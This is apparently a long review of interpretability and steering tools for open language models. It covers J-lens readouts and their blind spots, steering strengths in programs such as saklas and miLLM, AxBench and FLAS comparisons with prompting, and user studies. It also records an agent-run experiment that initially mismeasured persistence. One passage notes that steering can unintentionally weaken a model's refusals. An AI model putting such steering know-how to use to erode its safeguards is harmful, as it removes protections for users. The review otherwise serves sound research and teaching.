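Gurnee and colleagues measured how much the J-lens loses by listing only single tokens, using 126 questions whose hidden concept was one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts but sharply worse as the concepts got longer, and averaging the scores of a concept's tokens didn't help. The template lens, which has a direction for each whole word, did about equally well at every length. *Template lens*, a set of files for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, reports the same pattern on that model, though from a pilot with only 12 words.

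This also means that two models can have different readouts because of their tokenizers. Qwen's vocabulary includes some Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda's team found four of these, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", in the readout for crossword clues, puns and other ambiguous text. Nanda suspects that other models represent something similar, but that an English vocabulary has no single token for it.

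A word list doesn't show how its words relate to each other. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) found that intervening on the lens directions didn't change how the models assigned concepts to roles, such as who chases whom. On two of three models, the directions did have a narrow effect on what the model said about the roles.

### Words echoed from the prompt

In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on holding a concept in mind, naming the concept somewhere in the prompt was enough, in most trials, to bring it to the top of the readout at some layer and position. Telling the model not to think about the concept did little to prevent this, but telling it that the concept was irrelevant to the task worked much better.

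A user who writes "don't mention the rain" will therefore probably find "rain" in the grid. The readout is correct, since the activations encode rain, but it doesn't show that the model inferred anything or is about to mention rain. A word that appears in neither the conversation nor the model's upcoming answer is more informative, which is why the paper's accuracy tests used only such words.

### Early layers

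Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the first third of a model's layers contains little that words could express or whether the J-lens fails to read what is there. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives good evidence that the J-lens is at least part of the problem. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens showed "against" at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it at that position.

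Some of the R-lens's output there is less interesting, because it often lists the current token or a closely related one, such as "fifth" after "fourth". The R-lens also brought no improvement on the smallest models tested, so noise in the early rows of a small model may have another cause.

### Errors from the fitting text

On Claude, using more than ten passages brought only modest gains, and in the small-model experiment a lens from 65 passages gave almost the same results as one from 100. The greater danger in a small set is an unusual passage, because Gurnee and colleagues found that some Jacobians are far larger than the rest. If one of ten passages had a Jacobian 20 times the usual size, it would supply about 69 per cent of the total (20 out of 29). In a set of 1,000, it would supply about 2 per cent.

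Most lenses are fitted on short pieces of web pages or encyclopaedia articles, without template markers, instructions or long conversations. Even the lens for the chat version of Gemma 3 in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* was fitted on 25 passages of general text. Such lenses can still be useful for chat: Gurnee and colleagues tried several restrictions on the fitting text and found no meaningful improvement, and Nanda's lens gave sensible readouts for chat messages. However, neither result shows how much fitting a lens on real conversations would improve it.

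### A lens for the wrong version of the model

Companies usually release a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat version trained further from that base. A mismatched lens can load without an error, and *Jacobian Lens Playground* does not allow one version's lens to be used with the other. *RepBench* (2026) fits a separate J-lens for every version it tests, and *jspace lenses* fits its Gemma 4 lenses directly to the chat versions and records the exact revision.

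A mismatch is easy to miss because the last layers will still look right. Close to the output, J is nearly the identity matrix for any model, so even a wrong lens shows the next token. At earlier layers, the lens has to approximate the effect of more layers, each of which the chat training may have changed. If that training changed every later layer's effect by 1 per cent in the same direction, the error would grow to about 5 per cent over 5 layers and 49 per cent over 40. Real changes would partly cancel out, so this is close to a worst case. The tuned lens that worked on both LLaMA and Vicuna suggests that the damage is sometimes small, but any damage would show in the middle layers, which users care about most.

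### Why a missing word proves little

A concept can be missing from a lens readout even though the model is representing it. If a user asks for a story about a lost umbrella and "rain" isn't in the readout, the concept might have no single token, appear only at an early layer, or rank just below the ten tokens shown. It might also be in the activation in a form that the lens doesn't cover. According to *Global Workspace in LLMs*, a summary of Anthropic's paper, the J-lens directions account for at most about 10 per cent of the activations' variance. Much of the rest may be grammar and bookkeeping, but not all of it is.

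Gurnee and colleagues showed that a J-lens readout can miss information the model represents or uses. A sentence in the past tense raised the score of a tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. In another test, the model used British spelling, continuing a passage with "colour", but the dialect's name appeared in the readout at few or no positions. It appeared at several when the question asked for the dialect.

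*Pranav Viswanath's Shortform* describes a test on Llama 70B using known concepts, such as "elephant". Viswanath split each concept's vector into the part that J-lens directions can express and the remainder, then added each part to the activations separately. The model reported the addition of the J-lens part but denied noticing the remainder. A natural language autoencoder still detected the concept when only the remainder was added, and the remainder also influenced the model's behaviour. Verbalizers can invent details, but he could check this one's output because he knew which concept he had added.

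The averaged derivative can also miss a coordinate that determines the output. Suppose a coordinate is always either −5 or +5, and a later layer writes "rain" whenever it is positive. A tiny change to either value doesn't alter the output, so the derivative is zero in every passage and so is its average. The J-lens would therefore miss this coordinate, whereas a straight line fitted to the data would detect it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that the averaged Jacobian matches the best linear readout if activations follow a bell curve. It attributes differences between the two to activations that don't follow one and to nonlinear steps like the switch in this example.

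A missing word is still only weak evidence that the concept is absent. In the small-model experiment, the hidden concept was readable in 26 of the 37 questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered correctly, or 70 per cent. Suppose the model used the concept every time, and the lens falsely shows it in 5 per cent of other cases, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the concept is as likely to be present as absent before the user checks the lens, the chance that it is present falls to 24 per cent when the word is missing and rises to 93 per cent when the word appears. False alarms matter most for a user who watches many chats for something rare. If only one conversation in a hundred involves the concept, the word's appearance raises the chance to just 12 per cent.

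### Lenses as a source of hypotheses

Nanda accepts most of these criticisms. He expects the J-lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He still plans to use it, because almost no interpretability method meets a higher standard and because it is meant to suggest explanations that a person might not have thought of. Researchers can then test those explanations with other methods. If two imperfect methods with different weaknesses support the same explanation, that is better evidence than either gives alone.

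His team's work on the Chinese phrases is one example. The team had not been looking for "what does it mean" when it turned up in the readouts for ambiguous sentences. They guessed that it played a part in how the model identified the kind of text it was reading, and tested this by steering against those directions. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unsteered model recognised the pun, while the steered one praised the egg as a nutritious breakfast. Across 50 replies to each of six prompts, this steering reduced recognition of the context more than the comparison steering did.

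The test was inconclusive because ablating the same directions had little effect, the team had chosen prompts in which the phrases were prominent, and strong steering can simply make a model worse at its task. Nanda calls the result preliminary. But without the lens the team would have had no guess to test, and a wrong guess would have wasted only a short experiment. It is still unknown how many wrong guesses a user should expect for each good one, and Nanda asks for more data on this.

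## How reliably does steering produce the behaviour on its label?

A steering vector can change the model's reply, whereas a wrong word in a lens readout doesn't affect it. If the steering strength is too high, the reply can turn into nonsense, and if it is too low, there is no visible effect. Most programs leave the user to choose the strength.

### One vector at many strengths

In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which amplifying one SAE feature made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce it with the Eiffel Tower and an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On Neuronpedia he found a feature at layer 15 of 32 whose strongest activations all came from texts about the tower. He scaled its direction to length 1 and added it at every token.

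His first trials showed how hard it is to choose a steering strength. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when he asked for ideas for starting a business, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower.

He then tested steering strengths from 0 to about 14 on 50 everyday instructions. A judge model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 separately for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. Without using the judge, he also measured whether the word "eiffel" appeared, how much the reply repeated its own three-word sequences, and how improbable the reply was under the unsteered model.

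In this model, an activation's typical length roughly equals its layer number, so it is about 15 here. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, which is nearly true for a feature this rare, steering with strength α turns the activation by arctan(α/15).

| Strength | Share of the activation's length | Turn | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 18° | Almost the same as without steering |
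| 8.5 | 57% | 30° | Best overall score |
| 11 | 73% | 36° | Good for one question, gibberish for another |
| Over 20 | Over 133% | Over 53° | Almost always gibberish |

To pick the best strength, Louapre combined the judge's three scores with a harmonic mean, as AxBench does:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three scores makes the overall score zero, so a fluent reply that never mentions the tower gets no credit. With a simple average, a steering strength of zero would have come out best, because the unsteered model gets full marks on two of the three.

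At the best steering strength, 8.5, replies to 400 instructions averaged 1.03 for referring to the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The overall score averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to refer to the tower in every response. A single reply's overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so at least 56 per cent of the steered replies must have scored zero on at least one of the three measures.

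Louapre found that clamping the feature, which means holding it at a fixed value instead of adding the same amount at every token, produced more mentions of the tower without making the text less fluent. He suspects that other features in the model counteract an added vector, and gives the example of a reply in which the model wrote "I'm the Eiffel Tower" and then took it back. Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective than adding on Gemma, so both are worth trying. Louapre also got more fluent replies by using a lower temperature (0.5) with a mild repetition penalty (1.1). Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at four layers was only slightly better than steering one.

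Repetition was a good warning sign, and a user can spot it without a judge model. It had a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and instruction-following. In short answers, trouble usually began when more than a fifth of the three-word sequences were repeats.

### Strength scales in two programs

The chat servers saklas and miLLM each provide a guide to their strength settings. The saklas figures come from version 2, before the program became drowse.ai, and the miLLM figures come from miLLM's *Feature Steering*.

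| Program | Slight effect | Clear effect | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| saklas | 0.1–0.3 | 0.3–0.6 | Incoherence begins at 0.6–0.8; gibberish at 0.8–1.0 |
| miLLM | 0.1–5 | 5–50 "moderate", 50–100 "strong" | Often repetitive or incoherent above 100 |

The programs saklas and miLLM apply steering strength differently, so a setting of 0.9 produces gibberish in one and has hardly any effect in the other. When saklas makes a vector, it scales the vector so that the same number has roughly the same effect in different models. It then adds the vector at every layer and restores the activation to its original length. miLLM multiplies an SAE feature's direction by the number the user typed and adds the result directly.

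miLLM's numbers are compatible with Neuronpedia's, where Louapre made his first trials. For his feature, miLLM's "moderate" range would run from just below the best setting to far into gibberish, and even 20, the top of the range that miLLM recommends for a first try, would probably be too strong. The documentation does warn that the effective range depends on the SAE and the layer.

Even within one program, a steering strength that suits one kind of vector may not suit another. The developer of saklas recommends strengths of 0.1 to 0.2 for vectors built with the help of an SAE, because the printed scale was calibrated on ordinary vectors. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* and found that on two of three models, vectors from a trained probe needed about 20 times the strength of difference-of-means vectors for a comparable effect.

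The ratio of the added vector's length to the activation's length is a better guide than the raw strength number. For steering at a single layer, half the typical activation length is a reasonable starting point, although that figure comes from one feature in one model. The user can then try two or three strengths on either side, with several prompts. The sweep tool in saklas runs a list of strengths and shows the results in a table.

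### AxBench: steering compared with prompting

A poor result on one concept, such as the Eiffel Tower, might be bad luck. The steering half of AxBench tested 500 concepts for each model and layer. For each concept, Wu and colleagues sampled ten everyday instructions, chose the best steering strength on half of them and scored the method on the other half. The results therefore include the tuning that a home user would have to do. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a separate prompt for each concept.

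The table shows overall scores out of 2 at layer 20, as collected by Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Difference of means, one of the best methods for detecting a concept in AxBench, was far behind prompting at producing one.

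ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did much better than difference of means with a vector of the same size, so part of the problem with difference of means is the choice of direction. ReFT-r1's training adjusts the vector so that it both detects the concept and makes the example answers more likely when added. Jin and colleagues cite a figure of about 666 trillion operations to train each concept, which takes a data-centre card a few seconds of arithmetic.

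Many AxBench concepts are odd things to ask of a chatbot because they come from automatic SAE labels. Fan and colleagues declined to reuse the list for this reason, citing "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" as an example. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested goals closer to what a home user might want, such as being professional, creative or technical. The post compared Goodfire's automatic steering with a plain instruction on two Llama models, using ten goals and 30 prompts per goal. The instruction was about the best method overall. Steering alone produced less of the requested behaviour and lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a scale of 1 to 5. So prompting's advantage doesn't seem to come only from AxBench's strange concepts.

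### FLAS, a learned method that beats prompting

An ordinary steering vector moves every token's activation by the same amount in the same direction. Jin and colleagues suspected that this was too restrictive. In their method, FLAS, a small network reads the current activation h and a written description c of the concept, such as "mentions the weather", and computes which way to move. The program takes three steps:

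h ← h + (T/3) · v(h, t, c)

Here v is the network's output, t is how far along the path the activation is, and T sets the overall strength. The network computes v again at each step, so the path can curve, and the move can differ from token to token. After training, the average cosine between the moves at two different tokens was 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1.

Jin and colleagues then tested FLAS on concepts that were not in its training data, with T fixed at 2 for every concept. FLAS scored 1.015 on the small Gemma, where prompting scored 0.762, and 1.113 on the larger one, where prompting scored 1.091. They describe it as the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench.

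The lead on the small model is large, but the lead of 0.022 on the larger one is too small to mean much, because scores on the small model varied by about 0.03 depending on which 100 concepts were in the test. AxBench's list of unseen concepts isn't public, so Jin and colleagues chose their own and took the prompting scores from earlier papers, which means the two methods were tested on different concepts. For concepts included in training, the lead on the larger model was a more convincing 0.11.

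Few home users could justify training FLAS for one vector. It was trained on about 16,000 concepts, and it did worse than prompting when trained on fewer than about 2,000. The network has 98 million parameters for the small Gemma and 255 million for the larger one, and it must be retrained for every base model. Training ran for at most 80,000 steps of 32 examples, each up to 256 tokens long, or up to 655 million tokens. Based on a rough count of the arithmetic operations, that would take up to a day on one A100 for the small model and two or three days for the larger.

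Someone who downloads a trained network skips the training and can steer towards a new concept by typing a description. However, the network slows generation. Each token took 52 milliseconds instead of 34 on the small model, and 80 instead of 57 on the larger one, while an ordinary vector added almost no time. Jin and colleagues expect optimised code to roughly halve this overhead.

### Variation between concepts and prompts

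An average score doesn't show whether a particular vector will work on the next message. To study this, Fan and colleagues generated 1.42 million steered replies from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model labelled each reply as steered too little (the concept is missing), successful, or steered too much (the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently). Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels. The researchers left out prompt-concept pairs where the unsteered reply already showed the concept.

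The table gives the percentage of successful replies for difference-of-means vectors.

| Model | All concepts | Surface form, such as emoji or capitals | Conversational moves, such as asking a clarifying question | Persona or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

These percentages cover every strength tested, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so a user who tunes the strength should do better. But averaged over concepts and prompts, the success rate was low at every strength, because the right strength for one concept was wrong for another. Some concepts went from no effect to incoherence with a small increase in strength, while others had a wide usable range. Prompts made a smaller difference.

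Surface form was the hardest to steer in Fan and colleagues' study, which is surprising because writing in capitals seems simpler than adopting a persona. But Makwana's J-lens vectors worked well for writing in capitals on Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models in that study. The two studies used different prompts and ways of judging success, and Fan and colleagues' figure averages 50 surface concepts, but one kind of vector may still produce a behaviour that another doesn't. Another post, *An exploration of the J-lens*, builds steering vectors from a modified version of the lens and publishes the steered replies, so readers can judge the effect themselves.

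Work on how vectors are made supports this explanation. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report that subtle changes to how they extracted the vector made seemingly unsteerable concepts completely steerable. Ye and colleagues, whose comparison of activation sources appeared earlier, measured how much their tail subtraction improved vectors built from averages. The table shows success rates at the best layer and strength for each.

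| Model | Average of examples with the behaviour | Minus examples without it | Minus the same unfinished reply without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |

AxBench made its difference-of-means vectors by averaging activations over example texts that already contained the concept. Vectors made from this type of text did poorly in Ye and colleagues' tests, so AxBench may underestimate what a carefully made vector can do. However, Ye and colleagues tested only 20 targets, most of them concrete ones such as coffee or happiness, and didn't compare their vectors with prompting. Even their best method failed on Llama almost half the time.

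A server could also detect an unsuitable steering strength before it finishes the reply. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier that compares steered and unsteered activations over the first six tokens. It detected about nine in ten cases of excessive steering, but it often mistook successful steering for steering that was too weak. When they used it to rank strengths for each prompt, they found one that worked almost as often as an exhaustive search did, with about 11 per cent as many generated tokens. None of the chat servers discussed here documents such a feature, though it could be very useful because users can't test a range of strengths before every message.

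The range of usable steering strengths may be narrower for larger models. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that a model may recover from weak steering and lose its abilities under strong steering, and that the gap between the two could close as models improve. It tested this by steering Gemma 3 models of different sizes with a vector for "owl" and asking them what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The test illustrates the idea, but one factual question isn't enough to settle it.

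### Lower scores on unrelated tasks

Even when steering produces the intended behaviour, it can make the model worse at other things. Tan and colleagues raised this concern about steering vectors in 2024, as did several other groups. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested whether it applies to SAE features. They amplified a feature that makes Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, more likely to decline a request. They then gave the model standard tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), which contain nothing it should decline.

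| Setting | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt asking for caution | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model scored lower because it gave more wrong answers. The researchers found no cases where it declined a question. On MMLU, it picked option C far more often than the others, and at the stronger setting its score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

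O'Brien and colleagues repeated the test with a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, in case their first choice of feature had been unlucky. Steering with this feature could lower the scores even more. In one reply, the steered model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, a comic that first appeared 30 years after his death. Steering the first behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its scores, from 68 to 59 per cent on MMLU and from 79 to 61 per cent on GSM8K.

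These features were held at high values whatever the prompt, and the damage grew quickly between 10 and 12. A weaker setting might do little harm, but it would also produce less of the behaviour the user wanted. Anyone who adds a cheerful vector to an assistant that also helps with arithmetic should therefore test its arithmetic before and after. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals, even if the user meant to change something else.

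### Directions that overlap

As with rain and snow in the earlier example, steering towards one trait also raises the score of any trait whose direction overlaps with it, in proportion to the cosine between them. saklas can compute this cosine for any pair of its vectors, and its developer has published some for two sizes of Gemma 4:

| First direction | Second direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Humorous rather than serious | Hallucinating rather than grounded | 0.53 to 0.66 |
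| Masculine rather than feminine | Traditional rather than progressive | 0.53 to 0.59 |

By this measure, when a user asks for more humour, the model also moves towards making things up, by more than half as much as it moves towards humour. This is a change in a score, and the developer doesn't report whether the humorous replies contained more false statements.

The developer may be right that the overlap comes from the model's own representation rather than from how saklas extracts the vectors, but the cosines aren't enough to prove it. saklas builds each of these directions from 45 pairs of generated sentences. If the humorous sentences exaggerate and the serious ones stick to facts, the difference between them will include exaggeration, even if the model represents humour and invention separately. This could happen with both sizes of Gemma. A better test would use jokes that contain only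 true statements.

saklas lets users remove an overlap by projection. The setting `0.3 humorous|hallucinating` steers towards humour after subtracting the part of its direction that points towards hallucination. With a cosine of 0.6, the remaining vector is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 times its original length, so the steering is somewhat weaker. It may also be less funny, if the part that was removed contributed to the jokes.

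### When is steering worth using instead of a system prompt?

For most requests that a user can put into a sentence, a system prompt is the better first choice. It outperformed ordinary vectors in all three comparisons above, and in O'Brien and colleagues' test it hardly changed the benchmark scores. It works on every server, takes a minute to write and doesn't require searching for a steering strength. This evidence fits well with Goedecke's doubts about steering, described earlier.

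The comparisons don't cover every use of steering, however. They scored single replies to short instructions, so they can't show which method remains more effective over a 50-turn conversation. They also tested whether a concept appeared at all, whereas a fiction writer may want slightly more ornate prose than the model's default. The writer can adjust this continuously with a vector, which saklas can make from a sample of text in the desired style. A prompt can include the same sample, but it then takes up context in every conversation.

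Prompted behaviour can also look forced. Louapre noticed that his prompted model seemed to mention the Eiffel Tower only to satisfy the prompt. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the target concept was numbers and their formatting, and the user asked how to care for a wooden table. The prompted model made a vague comparison with "a number's precise digits" and got no credit for the concept. The FLAS reply gave a humidity range and intervals for oiling the wood. This example came from the smaller Gemma, where FLAS had a clear lead. A model as large as Qwen3.8-27B probably follows such prompts better, leaving less room for steering to improve on them.

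The case for steering is stronger where instructions fail, such as when a habit from training persists whatever the user writes. Goedecke accepted this exception. Steering is also useful for experiments because it changes one direction at a time, while rewording a prompt changes many activations at once. In ordinary use, it makes sense to write a prompt first and keep the replies as a baseline. If they fall short, the user can try a weak vector on the same questions and keep it only if the replies improve without new mistakes elsewhere.

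## What goes wrong when non-specialists use these tools, and which checks help?

When users keep a vector only if it improves the replies, their judgment may be biased because they usually chose the vector and know when it is on. Readouts have a similar problem, since a user who expects to see "rain" is likely to notice it. Researchers have started to study how people without interpretability training use both kinds of tool. Most of these studies are small and ask participants how the tool felt to use, and few test whether participants drew correct conclusions.

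### What the user studies measured

An early example is TalkTuner (2024), a dashboard next to the chat that showed what the model had inferred about its user, such as age, gender and education. Users could also change these inferences and see how the answers changed. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that TalkTuner improved people's own ratings of transparency and of their experience. Users can see when such a dashboard gets their age wrong, but they can't tell whether the model guessed wrongly or the probe misread the model. Most readouts don't allow even this limited check.

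Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, compared people's impressions with measurements. Fourteen people used four versions of a Gemma chatbot for tasks such as choosing a present or planning a trip. One version took only ordinary prompts. The other three steered the model, with the strength set by a slider, by a few A-or-B questions beforehand, or by the tone of the user's messages. Participants had already rated their preferences, for example for luxury over budget options. The content of the replies correlated with those preferences at 0.46 with the slider and 0.03 with prompting alone, yet participants rated their control over these two versions about equally. They felt most in control of the version they liked best, whether or not it gave them more control. Because the sample was so small and everyone used the prompt-only version first, the correlations are less reliable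 than they look.

In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave 16 people automatically generated sliders. For each writing task, a program sampled 30 replies, found the directions along which their activations varied most, and had a second model name each direction. Compared with prompting, the median effort rating fell from 6 to 2 on a seven-point scale, and the average time per draft fell from 5.7 to 3.2 minutes. Participants thought they had succeeded about equally well with both methods. Fifteen of the 16 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. They were less sure that the sliders changed only what their labels described (median rating 4.5, where 4 is neutral). The study used only participants' own ratings and logged actions, so it shows that the sliders saved effort but not that the drafts were better.

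Two studies of readouts by the same team had different results. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. One group saw a sunburst chart of the traits their prompt activated. They found it helpful and trusted the chatbot more afterwards (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7), but they didn't revise their prompts more often, produce different chatbots or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. The effect on trust is also doubtful, because the change in trust over the session didn't differ reliably between the groups.

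Participants in that study also misjudged 11 of 15 traits, but the researchers used the readout as the correct answer. For the hallucination trait, the readout only weakly tracked the level requested in the test prompts. Some of the apparent misjudgments may therefore reflect errors in the readout.

The team's 2026 study is the best evidence so far that a readout can improve users' judgement. Its 246 participants predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt, talked to it, and then judged how it had behaved. The charts improved their performance by about a third of a standard deviation and reduced overconfidence, and a chart that updated at every turn worked better than a fixed one. The researchers had first checked the scores for all six traits against prompts written to produce each trait at ten different levels, which few people who make a probe at home will do. The study tested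 whether people could tell how the chatbot behaved, which is easier than working out why.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested understanding more directly with PatchLens, a web page that shows a logit lens grid and lets people drag an activation from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. They compared it with Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool, in a study of 61 non-experts. A knowledge test afterwards showed no detectable difference between the groups, but the study was too small to establish that the tools teach equally well. People explored more with PatchLens, where 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 using Transformer Explainer.

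There is even less evidence on steering. According to *From Attribution to Action* (2026), the most comprehensive human evaluation of steering had 190 participants, who rated how much emotion they perceived in steered text and how easy the text was to understand. These ratings can show whether readers notice an effect, but not whether users understand what caused it.

Studies of other AI systems suggest that people can agree with a system more without becoming more accurate. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay people could correct the concepts on which a classifier based its predictions. Doing so increased their agreement with the classifier in every group, but improved their accuracy only in the group with an inaccurate classifier. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites similar work in which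 explanations increased agreement with an AI whether it was right or wrong. Users of a steering dashboard may likewise be satisfied with it even when it doesn't make their judgments more accurate.

### Faults that produce no error message

Sometimes the software isn't doing what the user thinks. *Creative Writing Control Vectors*, a collection of steering files for fiction, warns that older versions of llama.cpp could load the first of several vectors and silently ignore the rest if the files didn't all end at the same layer. The collection's own example combines four vectors, for positive, dark, lawful and chaotic writing. A writer with an affected version could have adjusted all four without realizing that only the first had any effect.

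llama.cpp can also ignore control vectors altogether, as it once did for Command R and Qwen2. Later models brought the problem back. Release b8416 of llama.cpp had to add support for Qwen3.5 and Qwen-Next, along with other models that still lacked it. Before that release, someone steering one of these models would have seen perfectly normal replies and might have concluded that steering doesn't do much.

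One quick test detects both faults. The user keeps all the vectors loaded and raises the strength of one to perhaps 20 times its usual setting. If the reply turns to gibberish, that vector is reaching the model, and if the reply stays fluent, it probably isn't. The user then resets that vector and repeats the test with the next one. The test works even if a vector is mislabeled, because almost any vector produces gibberish when it is strong enough.

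Labels need a separate check. When a user asks saklas for a new concept, the model itself writes the pairs of contrasting sentences. If the two poles are lopsided, as in `human.artificial_intelligence`, the model sometimes writes the pairs the wrong way round, and the program then produces a clean vector that points in the wrong direction.

The trait monitor won't reveal the mistake if it uses the same reversed sentences. Suppose the user asks for a more human style. The program adds the reversed vector and the replies sound more like a machine, but the score for "human" goes up because adding a vector always raises the score along its own direction. To catch the mistake, the user has to read the replies, or open `statements.json` and check that the sentences under "positive" match the intended pole. If they don't, swapping the two sets and extracting the vector again fixes the problem.

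Automatically discovered sliders have a similar weakness, because a principal component has no natural sign. DimSteer uses a second model to identify which end shows more of the named quality, and flips the direction if necessary. In an earlier evaluation of the same discovery method, human raters judged the texts from the two ends of a slider accurate to their labels in about 76 per cent of ratings. Mallavarapu and Gu call each slider an "interface hypothesis", and it is sensible to treat a vector downloaded from a stranger the same way.

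### Mistakes in interpreting the results

Users can misread a readout even when the software works and the label is right. Suppose someone is writing a story about a lighthouse keeper with a local model, and "lonely" appears in the J-lens readout but not in the reply. The lens lists words that the model is disposed to output, and a story about a man alone on a rock is enough to explain why "lonely" is among them. The word may be missing from the reply only because it wasn't needed there. A user who overlooks these explanations could wrongly conclude that the model is secretly lonely.

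*J-Space* separates two questions that people often confuse. One is whether information is available to the model for reports and reasoning, which researchers can test by changing activations. The other is whether the model has any subjective experience, which no such experiment can settle without further philosophical assumptions. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda writes that Anthropic's paper didn't much change his view of whether models are conscious or matter morally.

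Users can also find patterns because they have so many words to look through. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on their own prompts. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This may reflect a real stereotype in the model, but the student was rightly "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Firm conclusions would require testing dozens of other job titles and counting how often nothing interesting appeared.

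A rough calculation shows why nearly everyone finds something. Suppose a user would be struck by any of 20 themes, such as sadness, death or their own home town, and each has a 10 per cent chance of appearing somewhere in the grid by chance. The probability that at least one appears is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If the user decides what counts as striking only after looking at the grid, the number of themes is probably much higher than 20.

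Comparing one steered reply with one unsteered reply is just as risky. If the model describes a rainy morning gloomily 60 per cent of the time, and a vector meant to make it less gloomy has no effect, there is a 24 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the unsteered reply is gloomy and the steered one isn't. About one user in four would therefore see the vector appear to work on the first try, and those users are the most likely to post a screenshot.

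Users may also mistake coloured words in the chat for causes of the model's output. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which people made this mistake about highlighted parts of an input that the model didn't rely on. If a sadness probe colours "drizzle" red, that doesn't mean the word made the rest of the reply sad.

### An experiment run mostly by an AI agent

Non-specialists can now have AI models do some of this work. In July 2026, Elie published *J-space, open models*, a page of six experiments on open models that extended Anthropic's workspace paper. He describes himself as "not an expert in this domain" and says that everything on the page except his opening message is "vibe coded". He had a few questions about Anthropic's paper, asked the AI model Fable to suggest more experiments, and let it run them almost autonomously on a computing cluster. He says he would never have had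 time to do them himself.

One experiment tested how long a small change in the middle layers keeps affecting the output. A standard J-lens can't measure this because it averages over all later positions, so the agent fitted a separate lens for each distance in six models, using 250 passages of 128 tokens each. In a Qwen model, the effect 96 tokens later was 56 per cent of the effect 12 tokens later. This seemed to fit the idea that the middle layers hold information for a long time.

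Much of this persistence came from using short passages. In a passage of 128 tokens, the effect of a change can be measured 96 tokens later only if the change happens within roughly the first 30 tokens, and those early positions may be unusual. In a repeat of the experiment with passages of 4,096 tokens, the figure for the same model dropped from 56 to 26 per cent, and the effect kept fading with distance. Other findings held, including that the effect faded most slowly in the early layers and fastest in the last ones.

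This is a fair example of what an amateur can gain from such help and what can go wrong. The question was good, the measurement was new, and the page reports the correction and links to the data. But a reader of the first result alone would have had little reason to doubt it. The page says every number was re-derived from the saved result files. That check catches copying errors, but it couldn't have caught this problem because the files correctly recorded a flawed measurement. Someone had to ask whether 128 tokens were enough. A non-expert may not know to ask, and the question is easier to overlook when an agent writes a polished article about its own results. Elie's warning at the top of the page and the published data are therefore useful to readers.

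### A checking procedure, with an example

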